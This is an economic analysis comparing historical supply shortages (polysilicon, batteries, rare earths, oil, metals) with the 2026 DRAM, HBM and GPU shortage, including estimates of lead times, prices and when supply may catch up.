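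The lower estimate is more plausible, because silicon use kept falling quickly during years of glut. Bernreuter Research attributes the later savings to thinner wafers, more efficient cells and diamond-coated saw wires, which can be thinner than older wires. Diamond wire was spreading rapidly in 2017, when silicon was cheap. Still, some of the later savings may have come from research that began during the shortage.

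The early figures are also uncertain. pv magazine (2023) cites the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE, which puts silicon use at 16 grams per watt in 2004 and just over 2 grams in 2021. If use was 16 grams in 2004, the fall to 10 grams in 2006 would have been 21% a year, which would make the shortage look much more important.

Savings that would have happened without the shortage still eased it. Reducing silicon use from 14 to 10 grams per watt let manufacturers make 40% more watts from the same amount of silicon. Firms that used less silicon than their competitors also had an advantage. In 2006 SunPower needed less than 8 grams per watt, according to Sun & Wind Energy. Saving 2 grams was worth $0.50 per watt at that year's average spot price, but only $0.09 at the average contract price. A firm with a good contract therefore had much less reason to economise than one buying at spot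 prices.

### Less pure silicon

Makers of upgraded metallurgical-grade silicon tried to avoid the expensive part of refining. They purified ordinary industrial silicon to about 99.999%, while even the lower grades of polysilicon reached 99.9999%. The extra boron and phosphorus left in the upgraded silicon can make solar cells less efficient.

At 2006 spot prices, switching to lower-purity silicon looked like an excellent trade. Suppose it cost $25 per kilogram instead of $250 and made cells 5% less efficient. At 10 grams of silicon per watt, the switch would save $2.25 per watt. If a module's other costs were $1.50 per watt, the lower efficiency would add about $0.08 per watt.

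By 2010 the cost advantage had gone. Sun & Wind Energy's *Superior top dog* (2010) reports that the Norwegian producer Elkem had raised its cost target from under $20 to about $25 per kilogram. An equipment supplier, which had an interest in selling conventional polysilicon plants, claimed that one could already produce at $27. At 7.2 grams per watt, the $2 difference saves about $0.01 per watt, far less than the $0.08 lost through lower efficiency.

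The American company Dow Corning and a subsidiary of the Canadian company Timminco had stopped production to work on a purer material. Calisolar, a Californian start-up, showed that better processing could remove most of the technical disadvantage. Its cells averaged 16.2% efficiency, and it expected to produce silicon for $12 per kilogram within five years. But in 2012 the price of polysilicon averaged $22 per kilogram, less than Elkem's target cost.

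### Modules without silicon

Cadmium telluride modules use a very thin layer of that semiconductor on glass instead of crystalline silicon, and First Solar makes most of them. It produced about 20 megawatts in 2005, 1,100 in 2009 and 2,000 in 2011, equivalent to about 1.5%, 14% and 6% of new solar installations worldwide. Factories made more modules than customers installed in 2009, so First Solar's share of production that year was nearer 10%. By 2023 its share was about 3%.

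First Solar's share peaked the year after the silicon price did, because factories planned during the shortage were still opening. The company's output kept growing after 2009, but output of silicon modules grew much faster. According to *Silicon and wafer materials 2011 overview*, crystalline silicon still met more than 80% of demand around 2011, so all thin-film technologies together met less than 20%.

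First Solar survived because its production costs were low enough to compete even without a silicon shortage. Solyndra, an American company that used a different thin-film material in glass tubes, had much higher costs. It went bankrupt in 2011, when silicon modules were far cheaper than when it planned its factory.

### Batteries without nickel and cobalt

Battery makers have replaced scarce metals more successfully, though not lithium. After cobalt prices rose steeply in 2017 and early 2018, many switched to cathodes with more nickel and less cobalt. A cathode with equal parts nickel, manganese and cobalt needs about 0.4 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour, while one with eight parts nickel to one part manganese and one part cobalt needs about 0.1. The switch made battery makers more dependent on nickel.

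Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which need neither nickel nor cobalt, grew from less than a fifth of electric-car battery capacity in 2020 to nearly half in 2024. The shift began before prices rose in 2022. In 2020 the Chinese manufacturer BYD introduced a design that packed LFP cells more tightly, which reduced their main disadvantage, that they store less energy for their size. China had also reduced subsidies that favoured batteries with more energy per kilogram.

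LFP batteries gave no protection from the 2022 lithium shortage, but they kept gaining market share after metal prices collapsed because they were still the cheaper option.

Sodium-ion batteries would replace lithium with sodium, so how much they can save depends on the price of lithium. At the 2022 peak, a kilowatt-hour of lithium-ion battery contained $48 of lithium. A manufacturer that planned on saving that amount would have saved only $6 by 2025, even if its own costs had fallen as planned.

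### Rare earths after China's restrictions

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, catalysts and glass polishing. In 2010 China produced more than 95% of them. That July it cut its export quota for the year by about 40%, and in September traders reported that shipments to Japan had stopped during a dispute over a fishing boat. Prices outside China rose, in some cases tenfold or more, by mid-2011, then fell most of the way back by the end of 2012.

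Users quickly cut their use of rare earths where they did not need a new product. Glass polishers recycled cerium, and oil refiners used catalysts with less lanthanum. Magnet makers took longer to learn to place dysprosium, which helps a magnet withstand heat, only where it was most useful. In 2012 Nissan introduced an electric-car motor with 40% less dysprosium. Foreign buyers did not use all of China's rare-earth export quota in 2011 and 2012. Lower demand was one reason, but smuggling, existing stocks and the movement of factories to China also contributed.

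The rare-earth savings in magnets lasted, but manufacturers still depended on China. Electric cars and wind turbines increased total demand for magnets, and when China restricted exports of dysprosium and other rare earths in April 2025, some foreign car plants had to stop production. New suppliers also struggled, including Molycorp, which reopened an American mine but went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell.

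### What lasts when the input is cheap again?

Reductions in input use usually last after prices fall, because a manufacturer that has already paid to redesign a motor or a saw has little reason to undo the work. Reductions that make the product worse are easier to reverse.

A substitute keeps its market only if it costs less than the scarce input at its ordinary price, as LFP does, or has some other advantage. Although the machines for processing Indian cotton had improved, its share of British imports had fallen back to the pre-war level by the late 1870s. India's total cotton exports stayed high for longer because mills in continental Europe bought more.

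How much firms invest in alternatives also depends on how long they expect a shortage to last. According to Hanlon, many British manufacturers believed that the end of slavery would make American cotton permanently scarcer and more expensive, so machines for Indian cotton looked like a reasonable long-term investment. Buyers who expect new supply within a few years have less reason to pay for a substitute that will take just as long to develop.

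## Why do some shortages clear in a few years and others last a decade?

In most of the shortages covered so far, prices fell most of the way back within six years. But oil stayed expensive for more than twelve years after 1973, and metals for about a decade after 2003. In both cases little new supply could arrive quickly, because the governments that owned the cheapest oil chose not to pump more and mining companies had few projects ready to build. This explanation is hard to test with only two long cases.

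### Six possible causes

The most obvious possible explanation is the time it takes to bring new supply online. The Thai disk industry was back to nearly full capacity about seven months after the floods. Bernreuter Research estimates that a polysilicon plant takes about three years, and Flamm estimates that a memory factory in the late 1980s took 1 to 2.5 years. A mine takes 16 years on average, counting from the discovery of the deposit.

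How long a shortage lasts also depends on the type of bottleneck. Any company with the money and know-how can build another factory, and several can do so at once, but a mine has to go where the ore is, and someone has to find the ore first. If a project is waiting for a permit, extra money does little to speed it up, because the decision rests with an authority or a court.

Suppliers may also be unwilling to expand. A few large ones may hold back to keep prices high. Firms that lost money on their last round of plants, as polysilicon refiners had before 2004, want more proof that demand will last.

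Demand keeps growing while suppliers build. If it grows 20% a year and a plant takes three years to build, the industry needs 73% more capacity by the time the plant opens. If a mine takes 14 years to open, growth of 4% a year produces the same gap. Builders can also misjudge the growth. In 2002, two solar industry veterans projected the industry's polysilicon needs up to 2010, but a comparison by Bernreuter Research shows that actual demand grew far faster.

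Substitutes shorten a shortage if buyers can switch to them faster than suppliers can add capacity. Governments can also shorten a shortage by releasing stockpiles or speeding up permits. They can prolong it by restricting exports or by capping prices, since a price cap gives buyers less reason to conserve and suppliers less reason to invest.

### How long does a mine take?

*From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) reports an average of 16 years from discovery to production for 232 deposits discovered since 1990. The 203 mines already in production took an average of 14 years. The other 29 have begun or completed feasibility studies but have not opened, and on current plans they will take nearly 30. For copper alone, S&P Global (2025) puts the average at about 17 years.

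Permits are the main reason for delay among mines due to open from 2026 onwards. The Resolution copper project in Arizona cleared its biggest federal hurdle in March 2026 but still needs state permits. Its opening may slip from 2030 to the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the deposit was discovered. In Ecuador, the government revoked the Loma Larga gold project's environmental licence four months after issuing it.

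Mine lead times seem to have become much longer. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo 2025) gives an average of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s. Part of this increase may come from how the sample is built. If a study includes only deposits discovered since 1990, as the 2026 edition does, no mine in its sample that opened in the 1990s can have taken more than ten years. The true increase is probably smaller, although the recent permit disputes are real.

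Most of the time needed to open a mine goes into exploration and studies, which companies can do before a shortage begins. In Manalo's (2023) breakdown of 127 mines, lead times ranged from 6 to 32 years. The average gold mine took 15.2 years, with 11.9 spent on exploration and studies and 3.3 on the decision to build, construction and start-up. For nickel mines, those last stages took 6.5 years. A mining company with a fully studied deposit can therefore respond to a high price in a few years, while one that has yet to find ore may need well over a decade.

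### Oil from 1973 to 1986

Arab oil producers cut output in October 1973, during a war with Israel. The inflation-adjusted price of crude oil more than tripled by 1974 and doubled again in 1979–80, after the Iranian revolution cut Iran's production. At the peak, oil cost more than five times as much as in 1970, according to *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986).

High prices brought little new oil at first. Output outside OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, grew slowly until 1976. Geologists had found the North Sea and Alaskan fields in the late 1960s, but large increases from these regions and Mexico did not begin until 1977. US output fell 16% between 1970 and 1976. Without Alaska, US output would have been 25% below its 1970 level even in 1985.

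OPEC's members had far cheaper oil and about two thirds of the world's reserves. In a comment published with Gately's paper, the economist M. A. Adelman calculated that they could have raised capacity to over 60 million barrels a day within a decade at a price of about $5 a barrel. Their actual capacity stayed near 34 million. A second commentator, James Griffin, noted that when demand approached that limit in the late 1970s, OPEC countries raised prices instead of drilling more wells. Adelman added that governments outside the cartel also held back oil and gas because they expected prices to keep rising.

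Buyers needed years to adjust. Gately estimated that a 10% higher oil price reduced American demand by about 0.5% in the first year but by 3.7% in the long run. In West Germany, the figures were 2% and 10%. American price controls, which the government did not fully lift until 1981, also weakened the incentive to save oil.

Oil demand and supply both eventually responded to high prices, and the responses overlapped with a recession. World oil demand fell by about 10% between 1979 and 1983. Production outside OPEC rose by 15% between 1980 and 1985, even though prices were already falling, because oil companies had already spent most of the money for their projects and would have saved little by stopping. Demand for OPEC's oil fell by nearly 40% in three years.

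Saudi Arabia then kept the price up by cutting its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985. From late 1985 it raised output to win back customers, and in the first half of 1986 the price fell by more than half, to about $12 a barrel. Adjusted for inflation, that was close to the price before the 1973 embargo.

Oil buyers faced actual shortages in 1973–74 and 1979–80, but in the last few years before 1986, oil was expensive even though much production capacity stood idle. High prices lasted so long in large part because producers held back output, and counting the years of high prices does not distinguish that restraint from a lack of wells.

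Forecasters misjudged both the start and the end of this period. In March 1974 Milton Friedman wrote that the Arab producers could not keep the price at $10 for long, even if they stopped exporting altogether. In 1980–81 researchers at Stanford compared ten models of the oil market, and none showed cheaper oil in 2000 than in 1980 in any scenario. After the collapse, Gately expected the price to return to its 1985 level within one to five years.

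The oil market had surpluses for much of the 17 years after 1986. The oil columnist Kemp notes that the inflation-adjusted price did not rise above its 1986 level for long until 2003. One reason, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, was that wells cost very little to run once their owners had paid for them. The same was true of polysilicon plants after 2011. Weak demand, partly caused by the collapse of the Soviet Union, also contributed. *Low for Longer?*, a 2016 Bank of Canada comparison of the 1986 and 2014 price falls, also describes more than a decade of relatively low prices.

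### Metals from 2003 to the early 2010s

The metals boom came from a jump in demand when there were too few mines, not from a cartel. Metals had been cheap for most of the previous three decades, so mining companies had explored little and built few mines. Then demand jumped, above all in China. Copper rose from an average of about $1,800 a tonne in 2003 to about $8,800 in 2011. Between 2006 and 2013, China's copper use grew by more than total world use did, because use in the rest of the world fell.

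*The boom in mineral markets* (Radetzki, Eggert and colleagues, 2008) argued that the boom would end once new mines opened, which might take a decade or longer, and that a severe recession could end it much earlier. Companies needed time to become convinced that high prices would last, then to raise money, obtain permits and build the mines. Other analysts predicted a "supercycle", with high prices for 20 to 30 years.

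The recession came within months, and metal prices fell by more than 40% between the spring of 2008 and early 2009. *The great metals boom* (Humphreys, 2010) treated the boom as over and attributed it to an unusually strong rise in demand and a slow response from suppliers. But the recession, the worst since the 1930s, had only interrupted the boom. China kept growing, and by early 2011 metal prices were higher than before the crisis. They fell over the next few years as Chinese growth slowed, and by 2014 large new mines had opened, especially for iron ore. Radetzki and colleagues were therefore about right on how long new supply would take.

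Copper never fell back to its 2003 price. Even in 2016, at the bottom of the slump that followed, it averaged about $4,900 a tonne. Higher production costs probably explain some of the increase. Manalo describes how copper companies have moved to deeper, poorer deposits that need more exploration and infrastructure. New mines can end a shortage without restoring the old price if their ore costs more to extract.

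### The episodes side by side

Years in the table run from when prices began to rise. Where no source gives a lead time, the table instead shows the time until new plants opened or manufacturers caught up with orders.

| Episode and price | Cause | Lead time of new supply | Peak price multiple | Years to recovery of level | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, 1973 | Output cuts by producers | About 10 years for new regions | Over 5 (from 1970) | About 13 | Low prices until about 2003 |
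| Memory chips, 1987 (256K) | Demand and Japanese output limits | 1–2.5 years | 1.6 | About 4 | Weak demand and production cuts |
| Wind turbines, 2002 (per kW) | Demand, larger turbines, weak dollar | About 3 years | 2 | About 18 | Idle factories |
| Copper, 2003 | Demand | About 17 years from discovery | 5 | Never | Slump until 2016 |
| Polysilicon, 2004 (spot) | Demand | 3 years | 17 | 8 (modules 5) | Glut, over 40 plants closed |
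| Rare earths, 2010 | Chinese export limits | Years for a new mine | 10 or more for some | About 2 for most of the rise | Bankruptcy of a reopened American mine |
| Hard disks, 2011 (retail, per GB) | Floods | 7 months for repairs | 1.7 | 2 | Slower fall in prices |
| Memory chips, 2016 (contract) | Demand | 2–3 years | 2.7 | 3 | Price fell by two thirds |
| Lithium, 2020 (China) | Demand | Short for idled mines, long for new ones | 13 | Not by 2025 (packs 2) | Glut, then a second rise |
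| Polysilicon, 2020 (spot) | Demand and accidents | About 3 years | 6 | Under 5 | Glut, prices below cash cost |

Requiring a price to return to its pre-shortage level is a strict test and can mislead. Lithium's price collapsed after its 2022 peak but stayed above its 2020 level, because lithium was in a slump in 2020. A more useful test is whether the price lost most of its increase within six years, as it did in seven of the ten cases. Oil and copper took longer, apart from copper's brief plunge in 2008–09. Wind turbines fit neither group well, since the shortage explains only part of their price increase.

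Polysilicon and lithium prices rose much more than oil or copper prices and fell much sooner, so the size of a price increase doesn't predict how long it will last.

### Which causes separate the long cases from the short ones?

In most cases, shortages lasted longer when the total lead time for new supply was longer. Shortages of factory capacity eased within a few years, and both of the long shortages involved resources extracted from the ground. But lithium and rare earths also come from mines, and their prices fell quickly.

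Lithium companies had idled mines and postponed projects during the slump before 2020, so they did not have to start by looking for ore. Rare-earth users cut their consumption before new mines mattered much. How soon a shortage can ease therefore depends more on how much supply companies have already prepared and how quickly buyers can cut consumption than on how long the average new mine takes to develop.

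The number of suppliers does not distinguish short shortages from long ones. Three companies made nearly all DRAM in 2016, and that shortage ended in three years, while the metals boom lasted a decade despite many competing producers. Oil was different because the OPEC members with the cheapest reserves could expand production but preferred not to. Japan's trade ministry had also held back memory production in 1987, but South Korean firms could build their own factories, whereas nobody outside OPEC could drill for Saudi oil.

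Past losses had made suppliers cautious in almost every shortage that began with a surge in demand, whether it was short or long. These losses may help explain why shortages start, but they do little to explain when shortages end. Fast-growing demand is no better an explanation, since solar installations grew far faster than the use of metals, yet the polysilicon shortage ended sooner. Demand growth matters mainly in combination with lead time, as in the example of the 14-year mine.

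The availability of substitutes is also a poor predictor of how long a shortage lasts. The lithium shortage cleared faster than the oil shortage, even though battery makers had no ready replacement for lithium and power stations could replace oil with coal, gas or nuclear power, though only over years. Governments were active in both short and long shortages. China's export limits on rare earths lost much of their effect within two years because users found ways around them, whereas OPEC's governments controlled oil that buyers could not yet do without.

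None of these episodes depended mainly on a permit, so they don't show how long a permit-driven shortage would last. The mining data suggest it could last a very long time.

Even the explanations that seem to fit deserve caution. Excluding wind turbines, the table has nine cases, two of them long shortages. If an irrelevant feature occurs in exactly two of the nine, the chance that those are the two long ones is 1 in 36. With six such independent features, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 15%. The idea that prepared supply matters more than total lead time came from looking at the exceptions, so the same cases cannot confirm it.

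### Missing cases

Estimates of lead times for American mines can depend heavily on which mines are counted. In 2023 Manalo reported an average of 13 years, shorter than the world average, based on three mines that had already opened. In 2025, after including projects that had not yet opened, such as Resolution, Manalo reported an average of 19.1 years, among the longest in the world.

Lists of past shortages make them look shorter than they were, because they tend to leave out the longest ones. People remember the solar and battery shortages partly because prices later fell so far. When a price stays high, people tend to stop calling it a shortage. Analysts describe the slow fall in hard disk prices since 2013 as a technical slowdown, for good reasons, and they treat the higher copper price as normal. Shortages that are still going on are also left out, because they have no recovery time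 yet.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because few people outside an industry notice a shortage of an input that makes up a small share of costs, so short ones can go unrecorded. Nobody has a full list of either kind, so "seven out of ten" applies only to this table and is not an estimate of how likely the next shortage is to end within six years.

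## How do the GPU and memory shortages of 2026 compare with past ones?

Like the polysilicon and lithium shortages, the memory shortage of 2026 began when demand outgrew factory capacity. Prices have risen more than in either earlier memory shortage. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, rose 5.5-fold in eleven months, compared with a 2.7-fold rise in about two years after 2016. Rents for most GPUs have risen much less. Memory supply will probably catch up with demand around late 2028, when several new factories should be running, but prices could stay above their 2025 level for longer.

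### How an AI accelerator is made

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do an accelerator's calculations. Memory makers stack thin DRAM dies to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then joins the logic dies and HBM stacks in one package, with wiring dense enough to move data between them quickly. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them with the HBM about eight weeks before it ships, so the HBM has to arrive before packaging starts.

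In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging capacity, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could get more logic dies by outbidding phone and computer makers, but getting more HBM or packaging required new capacity. TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000. HBM is harder to expand because it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same factories.

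HBM also needs more factory capacity per bit. TrendForce's estimates, in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲*, give HBM 22% of DRAM wafers in 2026 but only 9% of the bits. The ratio is

(0.22 / 0.09) / (0.78 / 0.91) ≈ 2.9

so a bit of HBM takes up almost three times as much wafer as a bit of ordinary DRAM. (The wafer shares are for the end of the year, when HBM's share is highest, so the true ratio may be a little lower.) HBM dies are larger, partly because they need room for the connections that run down through the stack, and one faulty die can spoil a whole stack.

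TrendForce expects HBM to take about 30% of wafers in 2027. If the total stayed the same, ordinary DRAM would get about a tenth fewer wafers. This is how demand for AI chips creates a memory shortage for phones and laptops.

### What happened to GPU rents?

The previous GPU shortage began in 2023. Rents for Nvidia's H100 peaked near $8 an hour in early 2024 and had fallen by 60 to 70% by early 2026, according to Barkr, which publishes an index of second-hand GPU prices. Neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out GPUs, had bought many of them and competed for customers.

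When H100 rental prices began to recover depends on the measure. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that prices for one-year contracts rose from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and attributes the rise to growing use of AI models, especially for programming and for making images and video. But in a different series, H100 rents fell during the first quarter to about 23% below their January level and recovered only later.

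SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year contracts. Customers rent most GPU capacity for six months or more, at prices they negotiate privately. On-demand providers post a fixed hourly price and change it only occasionally. When demand rises, their machines fill up before the price rises, so nobody may be able to rent a GPU at the posted price.

This helps explain the two prices for mid-October 2026 in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $2.74 an hour comes from completed rentals from neoclouds and gives more weight to larger ones. The $3.53 figure is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. CF Benchmarks also builds its H100 index from listed prices. Completed rentals are better evidence of what customers pay, and they put the H100's rental price at about a third of its 2024 peak.

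Reports of how much GPU rents rose during 2026 differ even when they cite the same data. Asianet Newsable reports that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and H200 rents 160%. An article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, gives 54% and 143%. Both cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from Ornn. Ornn's index includes only completed transactions, according to the exchange operator ICE.

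The 54% figure may compare the H100's rent with a falling benchmark rather than with its earlier rent. Asianet Newsable also reports that rents were 9 to 143% above what they would have been if GPUs lost value evenly over six years, and those are exactly the smallest and largest increases in the Russian article. That benchmark falls by 12.5% over nine months, so a rent that had risen 35% would be 54% above it. But this explanation doesn't fit the H200, because a 160% rise would put its rent more than 160% above the benchmark, which exceeds the reported maximum of 143%. The articles may also use different dates, so 35% is the safer figure for the H100 but not a certain one.

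For newer GPUs, the measured price increase depends heavily on the index. Ornn's price for the B200 more than doubled, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tunguz. Silicon Data, another data firm, recorded a rise of only 10 to 20%, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August, according to 世界新聞網's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. For the H100, Silicon Data's increase was about 50%, closer to Ornn's.

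### Did expensive credit raise rents?

Expensive credit probably explains only a small part of the recent rise in GPU rents, even though neoclouds borrow heavily to buy GPUs. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the GPU is never idle, repaying that sum over five years costs $0.74 an hour at 8% interest and $0.82 at 12%. These rates are only examples, but the difference between them is $0.08 an hour, or $0.16 if the rest of the server and the building cost as much as the GPU. One-year H100 contracts rose by $0.65 an hour in five months.

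Expensive credit could have a larger effect by preventing companies from buying GPUs, which would keep rents high for those already in use. But that would also weaken orders for servers and memory, and the prices of both kept rising. SemiAnalysis found that some operators delayed or abandoned projects early in 2026, but it attributes this to server prices rather than borrowing costs. Large borrowers could also still raise money. Elon Musk said in the autumn that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt for GPUs and data centres.

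Credit was therefore probably a minor cause of the rise in rents. It may matter more from now on, since investors have begun to question whether heavily indebted neoclouds can earn enough to repay their loans.

### Why did ordinary DRAM overtake HBM?

In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E memory still cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). That October, TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 18 to 23% in the fourth quarter. They rose 45 to 50%, and by January TrendForce expected a further rise of 55 to 60%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). BloombergNEF had also underestimated the lithium shortage.

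By September 2026, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $48, or $3.00 per gigabit, while HBM4, the newest generation of HBM on sale, averaged $2.05 per gigabit. At those prices, a wafer used for DDR5 would earn about four times as much as one used for HBM4. The true gap is smaller because price caps protect many large buyers of ordinary DRAM. HBM prices lagged because makers and buyers usually agree on them for a whole year.

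Memory makers are now demanding more for HBM. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行*. Samsung's reported asking price is in the mid-to-high $4 range, about three times its HBM3E price, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*.

Much of the increase is profit for the memory makers. In November 2025, Korean media reported that SK Hynix would sell Nvidia 12-layer HBM4 stacks for about $550, up from about $350 for HBM3E, while its production cost rose by 30% (陳, in *漲逾150%！韓媒：三星HBM4對輝達供應價格看齊SK海力士*). If SK Hynix wasn't selling HBM3E at a loss, its production cost rose by at most $105 per stack, so at least $95 of the $200 price increase was extra margin. The increase forecast for 2027 is probably almost all margin, because it applies to the same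 generation of memory and yields normally improve with practice.

Contracts have protected memory buyers less than they protected solar firms. In 2008 the average spot price of polysilicon was more than five times the average contract price, because many contracts had fixed the price years before. Memory makers usually renegotiate prices each quarter, so contract prices have followed the market up. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory module maker, put the spot price only 30 to 50% above the contract price. His company pays that premium because its suppliers deliver less under contract than it needs.

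### What does more expensive memory add to an accelerator?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make (*NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*). HBM accounts for $2,900 and packaging for $1,100, while the logic dies make up less than 15%. The rest covers packages that fail testing, power components and assembly. Epoch AI also estimates a gross margin of about 80%, which implies a price of about $32,000. Memory is 45% of the production cost but only 9% of the price.

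TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027, which would add about $3,500 to the cost of making a B200. When a package fails testing, its memory is lost too, and Epoch AI estimates that 65 to 95% of packages work. If 80% do, the increase would be about $4,400 per working chip, bringing the total production cost to $10,800. The table shows how this would affect the chip's price.

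| Nvidia's response | Price | Change in price | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $32,000 | – | 80% |
| Absorbs the extra cost | $32,000 | 0% | 66% |
| Passes on exactly the extra cost | $36,400 | +14% | 70% |
| Keeps the same percentage margin | $54,000 | +69% | 80% |

The 121% increase partly reflects a shift to newer kinds of HBM, so it overstates the increase for a chip that keeps its old memory. Nvidia also has to pay for research and software out of its margin, which is probably lower on the complete systems that Nvidia mostly sells.

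Nvidia's margin is large enough that it could absorb the whole cost increase and still make a large profit. The available evidence suggests that sellers have instead raised prices by more than their costs rose. SemiAnalysis found that server makers did so early in 2026. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a GPU for workstations and servers, cost $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 by August 2026, according to The New Indian Express. Even if the price of the card's 96 gigabytes of memory had risen as much per gigabit as that of DDR5, this would have added only about $1,900, or a quarter of the card's price increase.

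Chip designers had already made accelerators more dependent on memory before HBM prices rose sharply. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of AI chip designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Solar manufacturers, by contrast, steadily reduced the amount of silicon they used per watt of capacity.

Chip designers are now considering smaller stacks, with 8 layers of DRAM instead of 12. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* reports TrendForce's estimate that these would cost 10 to 20% more per gigabit, because every stack needs the same base die. Each smaller stack would still cost 20 to 27% less than a larger one, and the same amount of DRAM would supply 50% more stacks. However, the product would be worse, because each GPU would have a third less memory.

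### How much new memory is coming?

The next table lists the main additions. The dates for Micron, Yongin and Pyeongtaek are those the companies had announced by late 2025, so they may have changed.

| New supply | Expected date |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix factory in Cheongju, South Korea | Already open |
| Samsung's HBM4 lines, from 20,000 to 150,000 wafers a month | End of 2026 |
| SK Hynix factory in Yongin, South Korea | 2027 |
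| Micron's first new factory in Idaho | Mid-2027 |
| Samsung's fifth plant in Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 |
| Most of China's planned new capacity | By late 2028 |

Some of this memory will replace ordinary DRAM rather than add to total supply, because Samsung's plan, as 陳 describes it, relies partly on converting existing lines. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects new factories to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028.

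A widely repeated figure is that supply will meet only 60% of demand by the end of 2027. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* applies this figure to AI memory in its headline but to HBM in its text. It also reports that manufacturers would need to raise output by 12% a year for two years to close the gap, and that the research firm Counterpoint expects 7.5%. Growth of 7.5% a year would bring supply to 92% of what is needed. The 60% figure therefore cannot describe the same market as the growth rates, and it does not imply a 40% shortage of all memory.

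"Demand" is also ambiguous. Buyers would order far more HBM at the old price than at twice that price, and some may order more than they need because they expect to receive only part of their order.

*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading DRAM makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. The figure more likely describes deliveries to module makers and other smaller buyers than total output. A cut of that size in total output would raise prices sharply, but TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise only 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026. In September, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reported that long-term agreements would worsen the imbalance in 2027, because chips promised to cloud companies are not available to anyone else.

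### Will the shortage end in 2028 or 2030?

SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year of the memory shortage, which he expects to last until at least 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The company knows its customers' plans, and long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Accelerators also keep needing more memory. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, for example, is due in 2027 and will have 384 gigabytes per GPU. If new factories mostly make HBM, they will produce only about a third as many bits as they would of ordinary DRAM. Memory makers also have reason to expand cautiously after their losses in 2023.

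Team Group expects supply and demand to balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Team Group buys chips, so it sees how much its suppliers deliver, and its date fits the schedule of factory openings. Its forecast gives only an earliest date, so it does not strictly contradict SK Hynix.

SK Hynix and Team Group both profit when customers expect a long shortage. SK Hynix can sign more long-term contracts at high prices. Team Group's gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter.

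Shih has warned that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. The price falls of 1989–1990 and 2018–2019 fit that pattern, though weaker demand contributed to both. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also identifies overcapacity as a risk.

In the past, shortages lasted longest when companies had little new supply ready and buyers could not quickly use less. Neither condition holds for memory now, because several factories are under construction and buyers outside AI are cutting back. The research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026. The three leading producers could still hold back supply, but China's new factories could add it, as Korean firms did in the late 1980s.

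Cloud companies may also approach the limit of what they can pay. TrendForce expects their capital spending to grow 50% in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47% to 68%. On those figures, spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. Extra memory is of little use without processors and buildings to go with it, so companies would have to raise their budgets or buy less memory.

Late 2028 is therefore the better guess. That would be about three years after prices began rising sharply, compared with a little over two years of rising prices in the shortage that began in mid-2016. If AI companies keep increasing their orders faster than the new factories can produce, 2030 is possible, though the wait would still be much shorter than the decade that metals took.

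Memory prices could stay above their old level even after supply and demand balance. Forecasters expect prices to flatten before they fall. Counterpoint expects them to stabilise around mid-2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), while TrendForce expects no fall before the end of that year. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts add up to a further rise of 19 to 51% between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. Even from $48, the DDR5 chip would have to fall 82% to return to $8.70. A fall as steep as the one in 2018–2019 would leave it at about $16.

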